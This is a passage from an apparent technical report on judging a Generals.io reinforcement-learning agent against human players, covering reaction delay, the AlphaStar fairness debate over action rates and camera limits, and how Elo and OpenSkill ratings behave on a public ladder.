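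The 2026 agent's input suits a player with no delay. It includes the changes in both sides' armies over the last seven turns, which show the effects of recent moves, but it has no way to represent orders that the agent has sent and the server has not yet carried out.

*At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018) studies how delay affects a learned agent in the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee. Agents in such games can win just by reacting faster than any person. Limiting the agent to human reaction speed quickly made standard reinforcement learning much weaker. The researchers added a second network that learned to predict how the game would develop during the delay, so the agent could choose its move for the predicted current state instead of the delayed one it observed. With it, the agent did well against professional players. A Generals.io agent would need less prediction, since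 it could compute the effect of its own pending orders exactly from the rules. It would only have to guess the opponent's moves and the contents of the fog.

### Slowing an agent down

The simplest way to remove a speed advantage that a test is not meant to measure is to delay the agent's actions. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II, played with delays and limits on its actions, and OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, had a fixed reaction time. On Generals.io, where turns last half a second, a short delay would change nothing. Adding 200 ms to each of the agent's decisions, roughly the time a person takes to react to a simple signal, would raise the median from 32 to 232 ms, but the orders would still arrive in the same turn and every game would go exactly as before. A delay affects play only if it pushes the total past half a second, and the order then arrives a whole turn late.

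An agent that has never trained with delay would also cope badly with it. Suppose each of its orders takes effect one turn late. The agent sees a large stack on cell A and orders it to cell B. On the next turn the board still shows the stack on A, so the agent repeats the order. The first order then moves the stack and leaves a single unit on A, so the second order does nothing. Meanwhile, the agent sees the stack on B and orders it to C, again twice. The stack moves at half speed because every second order is wasted. If such an agent lost to people, the result would show how it handles a situation it never trained for, but would be little evidence of how much its strength had depended on its speed.

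The better remedy is to train under the delay. The simulator would hold each player's orders for $d$ turns, and the network would receive its own pending orders as extra grids. This adds little computation per turn but requires retraining the agent, and the final run of the 2026 agent took 672 GPU-hours. A smaller comparison would take less compute. The eight runs that tested reward shaping took 382 GPU-hours in total, and the same design, with four networks trained at $d=0$ and four at $d=1$, would show how much one turn of delay matters between otherwise equal players. Straka and colleagues ran no experiment on delay.

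Testers would still have to choose how much delay to give the agent. People's delay varies. They are a turn or more behind when something surprises them, and effectively ahead of time when they have queued the right move in advance. An agent with a constant delay of one turn would be slower than a good player in the opening and perhaps about equal in a fight. The agent could be trained with a delay that varies from turn to turn, but someone would have to measure how human delays vary.

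Logging late moves would be easier than either remedy, though it addresses a different question, whether the agent played as intended. The replay file records the turn of every move. If the agent's own program also recorded which board state each order was based on, anyone could compare the two and count the orders that took effect late. The replay alone isn't enough, because a turn without a move looks the same whether the agent chose to pass or its order got lost. Straka and colleagues report inference times but no count of late orders. They timed only 5,190 turns, about 1% of those the agent played if its rated games were of average length.

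One late order can delay the ones after it, depending on how the server handles its queue. The agent sends one order for every board. If the server carries out a late order on the next turn, the order meant for that turn has to wait, and so does each one after it. The agent could then stay a turn behind until it passes for a turn or until the server skips an order that has become impossible. A program can avoid this by clearing the queue before it sends a new order, as people do by pressing a key.

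Because the server's updates list only changes, a bot like the one in the *generals.io Node.js Bot example* can't skip an old update. If two arrive together after a stall, the bot has to apply both and then respond only to the second.

Faults of this kind would all have hurt the agent, so they can't explain its wins. Opponents' lag could explain some of those wins, but nobody outside the site can measure it. A replay doesn't show whether an opponent lost a stack through a bad decision, a slow reaction or a slow connection.

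### Agents that think for longer than a turn

The 2026 agent uses less than a tenth of the time in its turn. Programs that search through many continuations, and especially language models that reason in text before they answer, can easily need more than a full turn. Organisers of strategy contests handle these slower programs in different ways.

At IEEE CoG 2025, an academic conference on games, one real-time contest ran its game at 20 ticks a second, which gave each agent 50 ms per decision. An agent could take longer, but it then acted on old information. One that needed 200 ms always responded to a position four ticks old. If both agents answered early, the game ran faster, which saved the organisers time. A late agent faced no penalty beyond the delay itself, as is also true for players of Generals.io.

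The *General Rules* of a competition in microRTS, a small strategy game made for research, give each bot 100 ms per game cycle. The organisers disqualify bots that, in their judgment, consistently take longer. The contest software clears unused memory just before it calls each bot, so that the clearing doesn't use up any of the bot's 100 ms. A bot must stop its background work when its time is up, so that its opponent can use the whole processor.

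In the MicroRTS LLM Competition, held at the IEEE's 2026 World Congress on Computational Intelligence, language models play against six conventional programs in a fixed order, on boards of 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 cells. Under the *Competition Rules*, a win against the first opponent is worth 10 points and wins against the other five are worth 15 or 20 each, up to 100 in total, with a bonus for fast wins. A loss, a draw or a timeout ends the run, so the score doesn't distinguish a model that plays badly from one that plays well but too slowly.

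On Generals.io, a language model that took ten seconds to answer would miss twenty turns. The two generals can start as little as 17 steps apart, so an enemy stack could cross the map and capture the model's general between one answer and the next. Premoving would help the model as it helps people, because the model could answer with a list of twenty moves and plan the next list while the server played the first. This might work quite well in the opening, when little happens that a player can't foresee. Once the armies met, the last moves of each list would be based on a board the model had seen ten seconds earlier.

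A faster program could handle the moves that can't wait, while the language model chose a goal every few seconds. Human.exe already has about thirty plans that a slower model could choose from. This pair would be fast enough for real-time play, but its results would no longer measure the language model alone, because the fast program would be fighting the battles. The organisers could instead pause the game while the model thinks. The results could then be credited to the model, but the game would no longer be real-time.

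## What makes a contest between a program and a person fair?

Pausing a real-time game so that a slow program can think helps the program, but most players would say it is no longer the same game. Whether a condition is fair depends on what the game ought to reward. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, start from the view, common in sport, that a competition is unfair if circumstances that should not affect it give one side a large advantage. Chess would be unfair if the better weightlifter started with better pieces, but nobody objects that weightlifting favors the strong. They also take from robot soccer the idea that the rules should preserve the essence of the game, so that if the robots win, most people will agree that they won at soccer rather than at a different game.

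### Seven ways the two sides can differ

Canaan and colleagues sort common complaints about these contests into seven kinds. Input fairness concerns the information each side receives. OpenAI Five got the health and attack strength of every visible Dota 2 unit as numbers, while a person has to click on each unit to read them. Output fairness concerns what each side can do, and how quickly and precisely. OpenAI Five only had to specify an ability, a target and an offset, while a person has to press the right keys and hit the target with the mouse.

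Experience fairness concerns how long each side has played and under what conditions. Knowledge fairness concerns what knowledge each side has been given by other people, such as a book of chess openings, and what each side knows about the other. When Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, he complained that IBM had not let him see the computer's earlier games. IBM had prepared openings it expected Kasparov to play, although none of them came up.

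Compute fairness concerns processing power, which is hard to compare between a brain and a chip. Psychological fairness concerns fear, tiredness and stress, which so far affect only people. Common-sense fairness concerns everyday knowledge. People usually have the advantage here because they already know that fire is dangerous and that a cracked wall may break.

Organisers of contests between people regulate input and output, for example through weight classes, and mostly count the rest as skill. We admire a player who calculates further ahead or stays calm, but an opponent may call the same strengths unfair in a machine. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair contest would need a machine equivalent to a person, with a human body and a human life's experience. They don't think this makes the results worthless. They observe that after a program wins with some advantage, researchers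 often try to win without it. This is roughly what happened with AlphaStar.

### AlphaStar's first matches

In StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game from Blizzard Entertainment, each player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy all of the opponent's buildings. Players choose one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units. The screen shows one part of the map in detail next to a small overview of the whole. To see or command units elsewhere, a player usually has to move the detailed view, called the camera.

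In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. DeepMind kept the results secret until 24 January 2019, when it published *AlphaStar* (2019) and streamed one more game against MaNa. Every game was Protoss against Protoss on the same map. MaNa specialises in Protoss, but TLO plays Zerg professionally, so Protoss was his second race.

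The two professionals also faced a different agent in each of their eleven games (Korzekwa, 2019, *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*). The agents came from a group that had trained against one another, with incentives to build different units, so a weakness that MaNa found in one game might be missing in the next.

In the ten games it won, AlphaStar did not have to move a camera. It received a list of all visible units anywhere on the map, with their properties, as if the view were zoomed all the way out. The fog of war still applied. To show that the agent had not won through speed, DeepMind compared actions per minute (APM), the usual measure of how fast a StarCraft player issues commands. AlphaStar averaged 277, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. It also took 350 ms on average to respond to what it observed. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through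 better decisions, not faster clicking, quicker reactions or the wider view.

To test the effect of the view, DeepMind compared two new agents, one with the old interface and one that had to move a camera. The camera agent was almost as strong on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, but that leaderboard rated agents by their games against other agents. The comparison also gave no evidence about clicking speed, because it changed only the view.

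On 24 January, MaNa beat a prototype that used the camera. That game didn't settle the question about the view either, because the prototype had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that had beaten MaNa. Korzekwa notes that the agents TLO faced, which had also trained for seven days, lost 94% of their training games against the agents MaNa faced. With so little training, the prototype might well have lost even with a full view of the map.

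### What an average hides

Much of the dispute was about Stalkers, Protoss units that shoot from a distance and can learn to teleport a few steps. A good force of heavily armored Immortals normally beats them. But a player can keep nearly all the Stalkers shooting throughout the fight by teleporting each one out of range just before it dies and bringing it back once the enemy has switched targets. AlphaStar did this so well against MaNa that his Immortals lost their usual advantage. Blizzard had balanced the units for people, who can't control a large group that precisely.

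An average action rate over a whole game doesn't show how fast a player acts in short bursts. A player who issues 300 actions in a minute at an even pace issues 25 in any five seconds. A program with the same average could issue 100 of its 300 actions during one five-second fight, a rate of 1,200 a minute, and the other 200 over the remaining 55 seconds.

Korzekwa analyzed the replays in five-second windows. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar had a lower average APM than MaNa (180 to 270) and a lower peak (495 to 615). But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching his selection back and forth between the workers and the main building, which had little effect on the game. AlphaStar reached its peak while giving orders to particular units in the battle that probably decided the game.

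Korzekwa examined 15 games between professionals. The players' peaks were often 550 to 600 actions per minute (APM) outside combat but mostly 200 to 350 in combat. The higher combat peaks tended to include repeated clicks or orders for new units back at the base. Holding down one key to order a row of identical units can add dozens of actions in a second or two. Korzekwa found no clear case of a professional exceeding 450 APM on combat orders alone. AlphaStar had a five-second peak of nearly 500 APM or more in every game it won against MaNa. It exceeded 400 APM for five seconds of combat 14 times, with perfect accuracy and no wasted clicks.

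Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar was faster than a person needs to be to win a professional game, and that its speed had substantially influenced the match. This doesn't show that a slower AlphaStar would have lost. Korzekwa had expected the comparison to be easy, but had to judge by eye which actions belonged to the fighting. DeepMind partly conceded the point within a week, when it noted on its chart that AlphaStar's effective APM in bursts was sometimes higher than either player's. It also explained that TLO's high average came partly from rapid-fire hotkeys.

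### New conditions for Battle.net

DeepMind then changed the conditions and had AlphaStar play on Battle.net, Blizzard's matchmaking service. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that people have not agreed on what makes a real-time match against a computer fair. They worked out the conditions with professional players and Blizzard employees.

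AlphaStar now had to use a camera. It received only the owner, type and position of enemy units outside the camera's view, and it could take some actions, such as placing a building, only within the view. The camera made it weaker. In a test with agents that had only learned to imitate human games, the version with the camera won 87% of its games against the strongest built-in opponent used for testing, compared with 96% for the version without it.

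AlphaStar could still select any group of its own units anywhere on the map, while a person has to drag a box around them or assign them to a number key beforehand. It also received details that a person has to remember or work out, such as how soon a unit could attack again. It could target points outside the camera view more precisely than people can, but points inside it less precisely, because its targets lay on a 256 by 256 grid covering the entire map.

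A separate program limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates. That is 264 a minute, but the game counts actions differently. A footnote to DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (October 2019) explains that one agent action can combine a selection, an ability and a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. The limit therefore allowed up to 66 counted actions in five seconds, or 792 APM, which is higher than the bursts Korzekwa had measured in the matches against MaNa. Each camera movement also used up one of the 22 actions, although the game's counter ignores camera movement.

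The limit also didn't require the agent to space its actions evenly. The agent could issue all 22 in the first second of a fight and then wait.

In practice, AlphaStar's peak action rates were lower than those of human players. Vinyals and colleagues report effective actions per minute, the game's own count, which leaves out many redundant commands. Playing Terran, AlphaStar averaged 183 and human players 174, but in the fastest 0.1% of moments AlphaStar's rate was 487 and theirs was 671. For Protoss, the averages were 187 for AlphaStar and 165 for human players, and the rates in the fastest moments were 503 and 739. People's fastest moments often include held-down keys, so this comparison has the same weakness that Korzekwa had pointed out in January's figures. Korzekwa also looked at replays that players had posted of that summer's games against suspected AlphaStar accounts. Those accounts'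 peaks were about 380 APM and did not come during combat, which is better evidence that the limits had changed how the agent fought.

AlphaStar's reactions were delayed in two ways. Its actions reached the game about 110 ms after it observed a frame. It also decided in advance when to observe next, on average 370 ms later and sometimes several seconds later. With an average gap, it would respond about 110 ms after an event that happened just before it looked, and about 480 ms after one that happened just after it looked. The 110 ms delay applied only in live games, so AlphaStar had not trained with it.

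In a statement in the paper, TLO describes AlphaStar's control as excellent but not beyond what a person could in theory achieve, and its play as very fair overall. With the limited camera, AlphaStar no longer noticed everything when TLO attacked in several places at once. TLO had lost to the earlier version and was well placed to compare the two, but had also advised DeepMind on the limits and is one of the paper's authors, so the statement is expert opinion from inside the project.

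### Three versions on the ladder

Vinyals and colleagues tested agents from three stages of training, with a separate agent for each race at every stage. The supervised agents had learned only from human games. The midpoint agents had also trained for 27 days in a league, a growing population of agents that included some trained only to find weaknesses in the others. The final agents had trained in the league for 44 days.

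Each supervised agent played 30 games from a new, unranked account, and the midpoint agents also started unranked. Most players on the European server had agreed to take part, and Blizzard's matchmaker chose the opponents from among them. AlphaStar played under anonymous names and without access to its opponents' identities.

The paper reports that the midpoint agents played 60 games per race, and that the team stopped this stage while the ratings were still rising because the accounts lost their anonymity after 50 games. It does not explain how that happened. Korzekwa describes players who examined their replays afterwards and noticed an opponent who never used control groups, the saved selections that every strong player relies on. If this gave the midpoint accounts away, a remaining difference between the agents' actions and people's had spoiled the blinding.

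Each final agent then played 30 more games, spread over several accounts to make it harder to recognise. The team gave those accounts starting ratings drawn from around the midpoint agents' estimated ratings, so that the final agents didn't have to climb from the bottom again. Because the games were split between accounts, the team no longer relied on the rating Battle.net displayed and instead calculated the rating that best fitted the results under Blizzard's own model.

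The supervised agents averaged 3,699 points on Blizzard's scale, which is better than 84% of ranked players. The midpoint agents were in the top 0.5%. The final agents had these results:

| AlphaStar's race | Rating | Games won | Against Protoss | Against Terran | Against Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 11 of 14 | 4 of 4 | 10 of 12 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 7 | 10 of 15 |
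| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 8 of 14 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 6 |

All three ratings were at the level of Grandmaster, the highest league, and above those of 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. Up to about 180 people were still ahead of AlphaStar, so this test does not show that it was better than the best players. The ten wins against professionals in December had come closer to suggesting that it was. The later agents had trained for longer, but they had to handle three races, four maps, the camera and a stricter limit on actions.

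Blizzard had changed the ladder's maps a few weeks before the test. Instead of retraining AlphaStar, the team had it play only on the four of the seven current maps that it had been trained on. Its opponents could also exclude up to three maps, so this was within the rules. But a person usually excludes a new map out of preference and could learn to play on it within a few games, whereas AlphaStar would have needed retraining.

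### Should a limit copy the human body?

Some critics wanted DeepMind to go further and have the agent read the pixels on the screen and steer a mouse pointer that takes time to move. Canaan and colleagues think researchers shouldn't have to wait until agents can do this. Taken to the extreme, the requirement would mean solving computer vision before anybody could make progress on games, and even having a robot arm press the keys. An agent that plays from pixels would still judge better than a person whether a target is just within range.

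Other StarCraft players argued that the limits on a program should be strict enough to rule out speed as the explanation for a win, and don't need to match what a human body can do. On this view, if a program acts less often and less precisely than its opponent, reacts later and still wins, its advantage must lie in its decisions. One suggestion was a single delay of 400 to 500 ms, because even perfect clicking can't save a Stalker if the order arrives too late.

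This argument applies only when the program wins. If it loses under a severe handicap, it may have planned badly, or planned well and acted too late. A limit that is strict in one respect can also be generous in another. The limit on AlphaStar, for example, restricted how many actions the agent took over five seconds but not their accuracy.

Vinyals and colleagues also varied the action limit in a smaller experiment with shorter training, one map and only Protoss players. They rated each agent on an Elo scale against a fixed set of test agents. The agent scored 1,540 with the normal limit, 1,536 with half as many actions and 1,145 with a tenth. Agents with twice the limit or no limit were also weaker, at 1,411 and 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suspect that these agents spent their training perfecting unit control instead of learning a variety of strategies.

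Most of AlphaStar's strength in this setting did not depend on having the full 22 actions. But its opponents were other programs with the same precise control, so the experiment doesn't show how much that precision helped against people. It also doesn't support the idea that a faster AlphaStar would automatically have been better.

A more basic objection is that speed and thinking can't be separated in a game like StarCraft. Players can move their fingers much faster than they usually do in a fight, so on this account their limit is how quickly they can work out the next useful action, which they practise for years to speed up. An agent that finds the right action in a fraction of the time is then better at the skill that separates professionals from amateurs. This seems right for much of ordinary play, but it leaves out how accurately a person can click. MaNa may have known exactly which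 unit to save and still been unable to click accurately enough to save a dozen in a row.

### Generals.io on the same list

The rules of Generals.io avoid most of the dispute over APM. Each player gets one move per turn, or at most 120 a minute, less than half of MaNa's average. Unused moves don't carry over, so nobody can act in bursts. Giving an order takes little precision, though a person can still press the wrong key or, when premoving doesn't help, send a move too late.

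The two sides differ most in their attention. A person can have the whole board on the screen but can look closely at only one part at a time. The 2026 agent processes every cell on every turn, and any part of its network's input can influence any other within a single layer. The rules give each side only one move per turn, but the agent compares all its legal moves across the whole board before choosing one.

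Suppose a player watches four areas in rotation, one per turn. An enemy stack that comes out of the fog just after the player looks away from that area can move for three turns before the player sees it. On a small board, that may bring it right up to the general. The agent's input includes the stack from the first turn. When an opponent threatens two distant places at once, a person has to divide both attention and units between them, while the agent has to divide only its units.

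The agent also has an advantage in memory. Its input includes every castle, mountain and general it has discovered, the cells it has seen, and the cells its opponent has probably seen. A person has to remember most of this or look for it again. Straka and colleagues programmed these records by hand, so the network did not have to learn to keep them. AlphaStar had to learn what to remember, although it received details that people have to infer.

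StarCraft's camera gave DeepMind an obvious way to limit its agent's view. Generals.io has no camera, and Straka and colleagues did not limit their agent's view beyond the fog. A tester could add a limit, for example by refreshing only a 9-by-9 window of cells each turn and letting the agent choose where to put it. The agent would then have to decide when to check on its general, as people do. But the game doesn't set a window size, so the choice would be a matter of opinion, as the number 22 was for AlphaStar.

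The agent has had far more practice than its human opponents. The walkthrough *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* gives the total as 260 billion timesteps, but the settings in the paper imply only about 40 billion turns, or 80 billion positions counting both players' views. A person who has played 10,000 games of average length has seen about four million turns, a ten-thousandth of the agent's 40 billion. However, the agent trained only against itself, while its opponents had spent years playing against people.

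Knowledge of the opponent favored the humans. The agent had no input for the other player's name, so it treated the fiftieth game against somebody the same way as the first. Its opponents could study its replays on the site, which is what Kasparov had wanted from IBM. According to the walkthrough, the agent's strongest human opponents knew they were playing a bot. AlphaStar's opponents on Battle.net were not supposed to know that, and most had no chance to prepare.

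The gap in computing power between a program and a person is smaller during a game than in training. During a game, the Generals.io agent's laptop processor used perhaps a few tens of watts, roughly in the range of the human brain, while AlphaStar needed a high-end consumer graphics card. In training, the 12 learning agents in AlphaStar's league each used 32 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, about 405,000 chip-hours in all. The Generals.io agent took 672 GPU-hours, though the two kinds of chip are not directly comparable. No person could match either training total, but most of this computing went into practice, and organisers of human contests don't penalise players for practising.

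Only the people got tired, but common sense could, in principle, help them. During the event weekends when the ladder had lookouts and tunnels, a player could read the announcement and change plans within a game or two. The agent's 38 input grids cannot represent tunnels, so its makers would have had to change the input and retrain the agent.

### Who wins, and who plans better

A match shows who wins under its rules. Judging who plans better requires knowing who would win if both sides saw equally much and acted equally fast and precisely. Neither AlphaStar nor the Generals.io agent played under such conditions, so their results are evidence about planning only to the extent that differences in information, speed and precision can be ruled out as explanations.

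In December 2018, AlphaStar's agents beat two professionals in Protoss games on one map. These wins don't show that AlphaStar planned better, because it could also see everything in sight at once, control units precisely in bursts, and use a new agent in each game that its opponent hadn't played before. The Battle.net test measured where AlphaStar would rank among ordinary players if it had a camera, a limit on its actions and an anonymous account. Speed was less of an issue there, so its rank is better evidence about its decisions, but the rank doesn't separate good strategy from precise control of units.

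Bursts of fast actions and precise clicking cannot explain the agent's wins on Generals.io, so those wins are better evidence of good decisions than AlphaStar's wins in December 2018. They do not show whether the agent plans further ahead than its opponents or overlooks less. When a player loses a general to an unnoticed stack, the replay looks much the same as if the player had seen the stack and misjudged the danger.

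Slowing the game would help to distinguish the two. The same people could play the same checkpoint once with half-second turns and once with five-second turns, which would give them time to look over the whole board before each move. The agent would not use the extra time, so its choices would be made as before. If people did much better in the slow games, lack of time to look and think would explain part of their losses at normal speed. If they did no better, the agent's choices would be the likelier reason. Some players might also use the five seconds to plan several moves ahead, so their improvement would not come only from noticing more. Testing several speeds could reduce that problem, since looking over the board should take less time than planning.

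## How is skill estimated from ladder games?

The share of games won is a poor measure of a player's skill because it depends on the opponents. The 2026 agent won 82.5% of its rated games, but an average player could do as well by playing only beginners. Pokémon Showdown, a Pokémon battle site with its own public ladder, advises in *How the ladder works* against judging skill by wins and losses, because it matters much more whom a player has faced. A rating corrects for the opponents, but it relies on an assumption about how skill affects the chance of winning.

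### One number per player

Arpad Elo devised the best-known rating system for chess. Suppose each player has a strength $s$, and A beats B with probability $s_A/(s_A+s_B)$. A player with three times the strength of an opponent then wins three games in four. Elo's rating $R$ puts strength on a logarithmic scale, $s = 10^{R/400}$. Substituting this into the fraction gives A's expected score:

$$e_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

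The predicted result depends only on the difference between the two ratings. With a lead of 154 points, the power of ten is $10^{-0.385} \approx 0.412$, and $1/1.412 \approx 0.708$, so the leader should win about 71% of the games. The international chess federation's conversion table (FIDE, 2024) gives the same figure for leads of 154 to 162 points.

After each game, the winner takes points from the loser:

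$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(y_A - e_A),$$

where $y_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ sets the size of the steps. With $K=20$, the player who leads by 154 points gains 5.8 points for a win and loses 14.2 for a defeat. If that player really wins 70.8% of the games, the gains and losses cancel and the rating stays where it is on average. If the player wins more often, the rating climbs until the prediction matches the results.

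*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) describes the update as learning from prediction errors. Each prediction receives a penalty of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability assigned to the actual result. The slope of this penalty with respect to A's rating is proportional to $e_A - y_A$, so Elo's update changes the ratings slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. Over many games, the average penalty approaches that of the best fixed ratings chosen in hindsight, even if skill does not follow the formula's assumptions.

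The order of the games also affects a running rating, which is updated after each game. A player who loses ten games and then wins ten against equal opponents finishes with a higher rating than one who wins ten and then loses ten. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) contrasts running ratings with batch ratings, which fit all the games at once. Batch ratings ignore the order and are usually more accurate, but running ratings take less computation and are more useful for matchmaking, which needs a current rating after every game.

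### Means, uncertainties and stars

An Elo rating doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Generals.io uses OpenSkill, a free rating library that Joshy (2024) describes in *OpenSkill*. For each player, it stores a mean $\mu$, the best estimate of skill, and an uncertainty $\sigma$, the standard deviation of a bell curve around that estimate. On matches from the team game Overwatch, Joshy found that OpenSkill predicted 87.6% of the winners, compared with 92.4% for TrueSkill, Microsoft's older system of the same kind. OpenSkill ran about three times as fast.

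In a one-against-one game, the usual version of OpenSkill first works out a scale $c$ and a win probability $p_A$, then moves the mean:

$$c = \sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+2\beta^2},\qquad p_A = \frac{1}{1+e^{(\mu_B-\mu_A)/c}},\qquad \mu_A' = \mu_A + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{c}\,(y_A-p_A).$$

The constant $\beta$ stands for how much a player's performance varies from game to game. The factor $\sigma_A^2/c$ does the job of Elo's $K$, except that it is large for a newcomer and shrinks as the evidence builds up. The uncertainty falls after every game, whoever wins:

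$$\sigma_A'^2 = \sigma_A^2\left(1-\frac{\sigma_A^3}{c^3}\,p_A(1-p_A)\right).$$

It falls most when the game was close to a coin flip, because a result that everyone expected says little about either player.

Generals.io displays $\mu - 3\sigma$ as a player's stars. If the bell curve is right, there is about a 99.9% chance that the player's true skill is higher than this. When Straka and colleagues recomputed the ladder's ratings, they started every player at $\mu = 50$ and $\sigma = 16.7$, which is zero stars, and used $\beta = 8.3$. If two new players play each other, the winner's mean rises to 55.3 and the loser's falls to 44.7. Both uncertainties fall to 16.1, which gives the winner 6.9 stars and the loser −3.7. If the loser then wins a second game, that player has a mean of 50.8 and 3.9 stars, and the other has a mean of 49.2 and 2.2 stars, with both uncertainties at 15.6. Both players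 now have more stars than they started with, although each has won one game and lost one.

Stars therefore rise with games played even when skill is constant. A player whose mean stays at 110 while $\sigma$ falls from 6 to 3 goes from 92 stars to 101. The rise slows as $\sigma$ shrinks. OpenSkill can add a small amount $\tau^2$ to each player's variance before every game to allow for changes in skill, which stops $\sigma$ from falling to zero.

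Microsoft estimates that TrueSkill needs at least 12 games per player to identify skill in two-player games, and up to three times as many in practice. According to the Generals.io *Version History*, a question mark next to the stars means the rating is uncertain, and it fades as the rating becomes more certain.

### Ten weeks of first places

The site saves a table of the standings at the end of each week. Straka and colleagues compared the agent's higher-placed account with the best account that belonged neither to them nor to a known bot:

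| Season and week | Agent's account | Stars | Best other account | Stars | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43, week 7 | L_7d_gae90_30k_ema | 109.91 | shimatetsu | 107.26 | 2.65 |
| 43, week 8 | L_7d_gae90_30k_ema | 112.35 | shimatetsu | 102.31 | 10.04 |
| 43, week 9 | Average Joe | 114.13 | shimatetsu | 107.83 | 6.30 |
| 43, week 10 | Average Joe | 114.33 | Perihelion | 107.85 | 6.48 |
| 44, week 1 | Average Joe | 103.55 | Perihelion | 97.90 | 5.65 |
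| 44, week 2 | L_7d_gae90_30k_ema | 111.80 | Perihelion | 98.51 | 13.29 |
| 44, week 3 | L_7d_gae90_30k_ema | 105.38 | Sinyth | 100.01 | 5.37 |
| 44, week 4 | L_7d_gae90_30k_ema | 117.07 | zZz | 98.85 | 18.22 |
| 44, week 5 | L_7d_gae90_30k_ema | 119.48 | I Got Smoke | 99.05 | 20.43 |
| 44, week 6 | Average Joe | 121.92 | d3st1ny | 105.15 | 16.77 |

All ten of the agent's ratings, which range from 103.55 to 121.92, come from one unchanged network. Differences of ten stars or more can therefore come from the rating system, the opponents and luck, without any change in skill. A new season began on 3 May, and a week later the agent and its closest rival each had about ten stars fewer than at the end of the previous season.

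The gap between the agent and the best other account is also an imperfect measure of the agent's skill, because it grows when the other account's star count falls. Between week 9 of season 43 and week 5 of season 44 the gap grew by 14 stars, but the agent gained only 5.4. The rest came from the best other account, which had 107.83 stars in April and 99.05 in June.

The ten first places are much weaker evidence than ten independent results, because each week's stars carry over into the next. The researchers also had two accounts, and the table uses the higher one. This is a small advantage over a person with one account, though some of the strongest human players also had several.

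### What else moves a rating

Players lose about one star a day after 48 hours away from a ladder, according to the *Version History*. An earlier version of the rule mistakenly took two stars a day from higher-rated players. On Pokémon Showdown, a player rated 2,000 loses 12 points for a day without games, 5 points for a day with one to five games and none for a day with more. A program can avoid this decay by staying connected, which a person can't do while on holiday.

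The matchmaker's choice of opponents affects a player's rating because no rating formula fits perfectly. Suppose a player loses one game in twenty to a dropped connection, regardless of opponent. Against people 600 points weaker, Elo predicts that the player will win 97% of games, but the player wins only 92%, so the rating falls. Against equals, the player's expected score drops only from 50% to 47.5%, so the rating would settle at a different level. Tang and colleagues show that with arbitrary matchmaking, Elo can rank players in the wrong order even after unlimited games, and even when a consistent order exists.

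When a person plays on several accounts, each account has a larger $\sigma$, and so fewer stars, than one account with all the games would have. Perihelion and Sinyth, for example, are both accounts of Mithraaaa, and one or the other was the best other account in four of the ten weeks. Strong players' new accounts also distort the ratings of the people they beat. With $K=20$, a player rated 1,900 who loses to an expert's new account at 1,500 drops 18 points. Since 2021, Generals.io has not changed a player's rating after a loss to a lower-ranked opponent with fewer than ten games. Pokémon Showdown never lets a rating fall below 1,000, so nobody has to open a new account to escape a bad rating.

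Some games don't count toward a player's rank or rating. Since December 2024, public ladder games with special map features have not changed anyone's stars. The agent's unrated series against the 2025 agent also did not change either player's rating. The decay rule accounts for days when a ladder is closed.

Finally, the scale can drift as the population changes. Elo only moves points between players, so a newcomer who enters with 1,500 points, loses 200 and quits leaves those 200 points to the others. Improving players have the opposite effect, because they enter with low ratings and take points from people whose skill hasn't changed. FIDE faced falling ratings for this reason, according to ChessBase India's *New FIDE Rating and Title Regulations come into effect* (2024). It responded with a one-time increase for everyone rated between 1,000 and 2,000, according to its own *New rating regulations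 come into force* (2024). The developers of Generals.io had the reverse problem in 2017 and twice changed the formula to slow the growth of the top players' star ratings. As a result, 120 stars in 2026 can't be compared directly with 120 stars in an earlier year.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Elo and OpenSkill both rank all players on a single scale, which can't represent a circular pattern like rock-paper-scissors. Strategy games can have the same pattern. Suppose A, an all-out attacker, wins 75% of games against B, a greedy expander. B wins 75% against C, a careful defender, and C wins 75% against A. A 75% win rate corresponds to an Elo lead of 191 points. If A and C each play only B, the ratings settle at +191 for A, 0 for B and −191 for C. If A and B each play only C, B ends on +191, C on 0 and A on −191, so A drops from first to last even though no player has changed.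 If all three pairs play equally often, the three ratings are equal.

Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that, for any fixed pattern of pairings that connects all the players, Elo has exactly one set of ratings at which the expected change is zero. Those ratings depend on the pattern of pairings unless the players' advantages fit a single scale. One can test the fit by adding up the advantages around a loop. On a single scale, A's lead over B, B's over C and C's over A sum to zero, but in the example they sum to 573 points.

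Ratings can depend heavily on which opponents each agent played. A small table of bot ratings that Straka and Schmid published in 2025 fixes Flobot at 1,500 and puts HASP at 1,710, Human.exe at 2,018 and the 2025 agent at 2,052. HASP's 210-point lead over Flobot follows from its 77% win rate against that bot, and the 2025 agent's 552-point lead from its 96% win rate. The ratings therefore imply that the 2025 agent would beat HASP 88% of the time. But the two win rates come from separate experiments, and HASP had trained against Flobot, so direct games between the two agents could give a quite different figure.

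Researchers have built several systems that allow for cycles. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) introduced multidimensional Elo, or mElo, which adds further numbers to each player's rating to describe cyclic advantages. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) uses two scores per player, $u$ and $v$, so that

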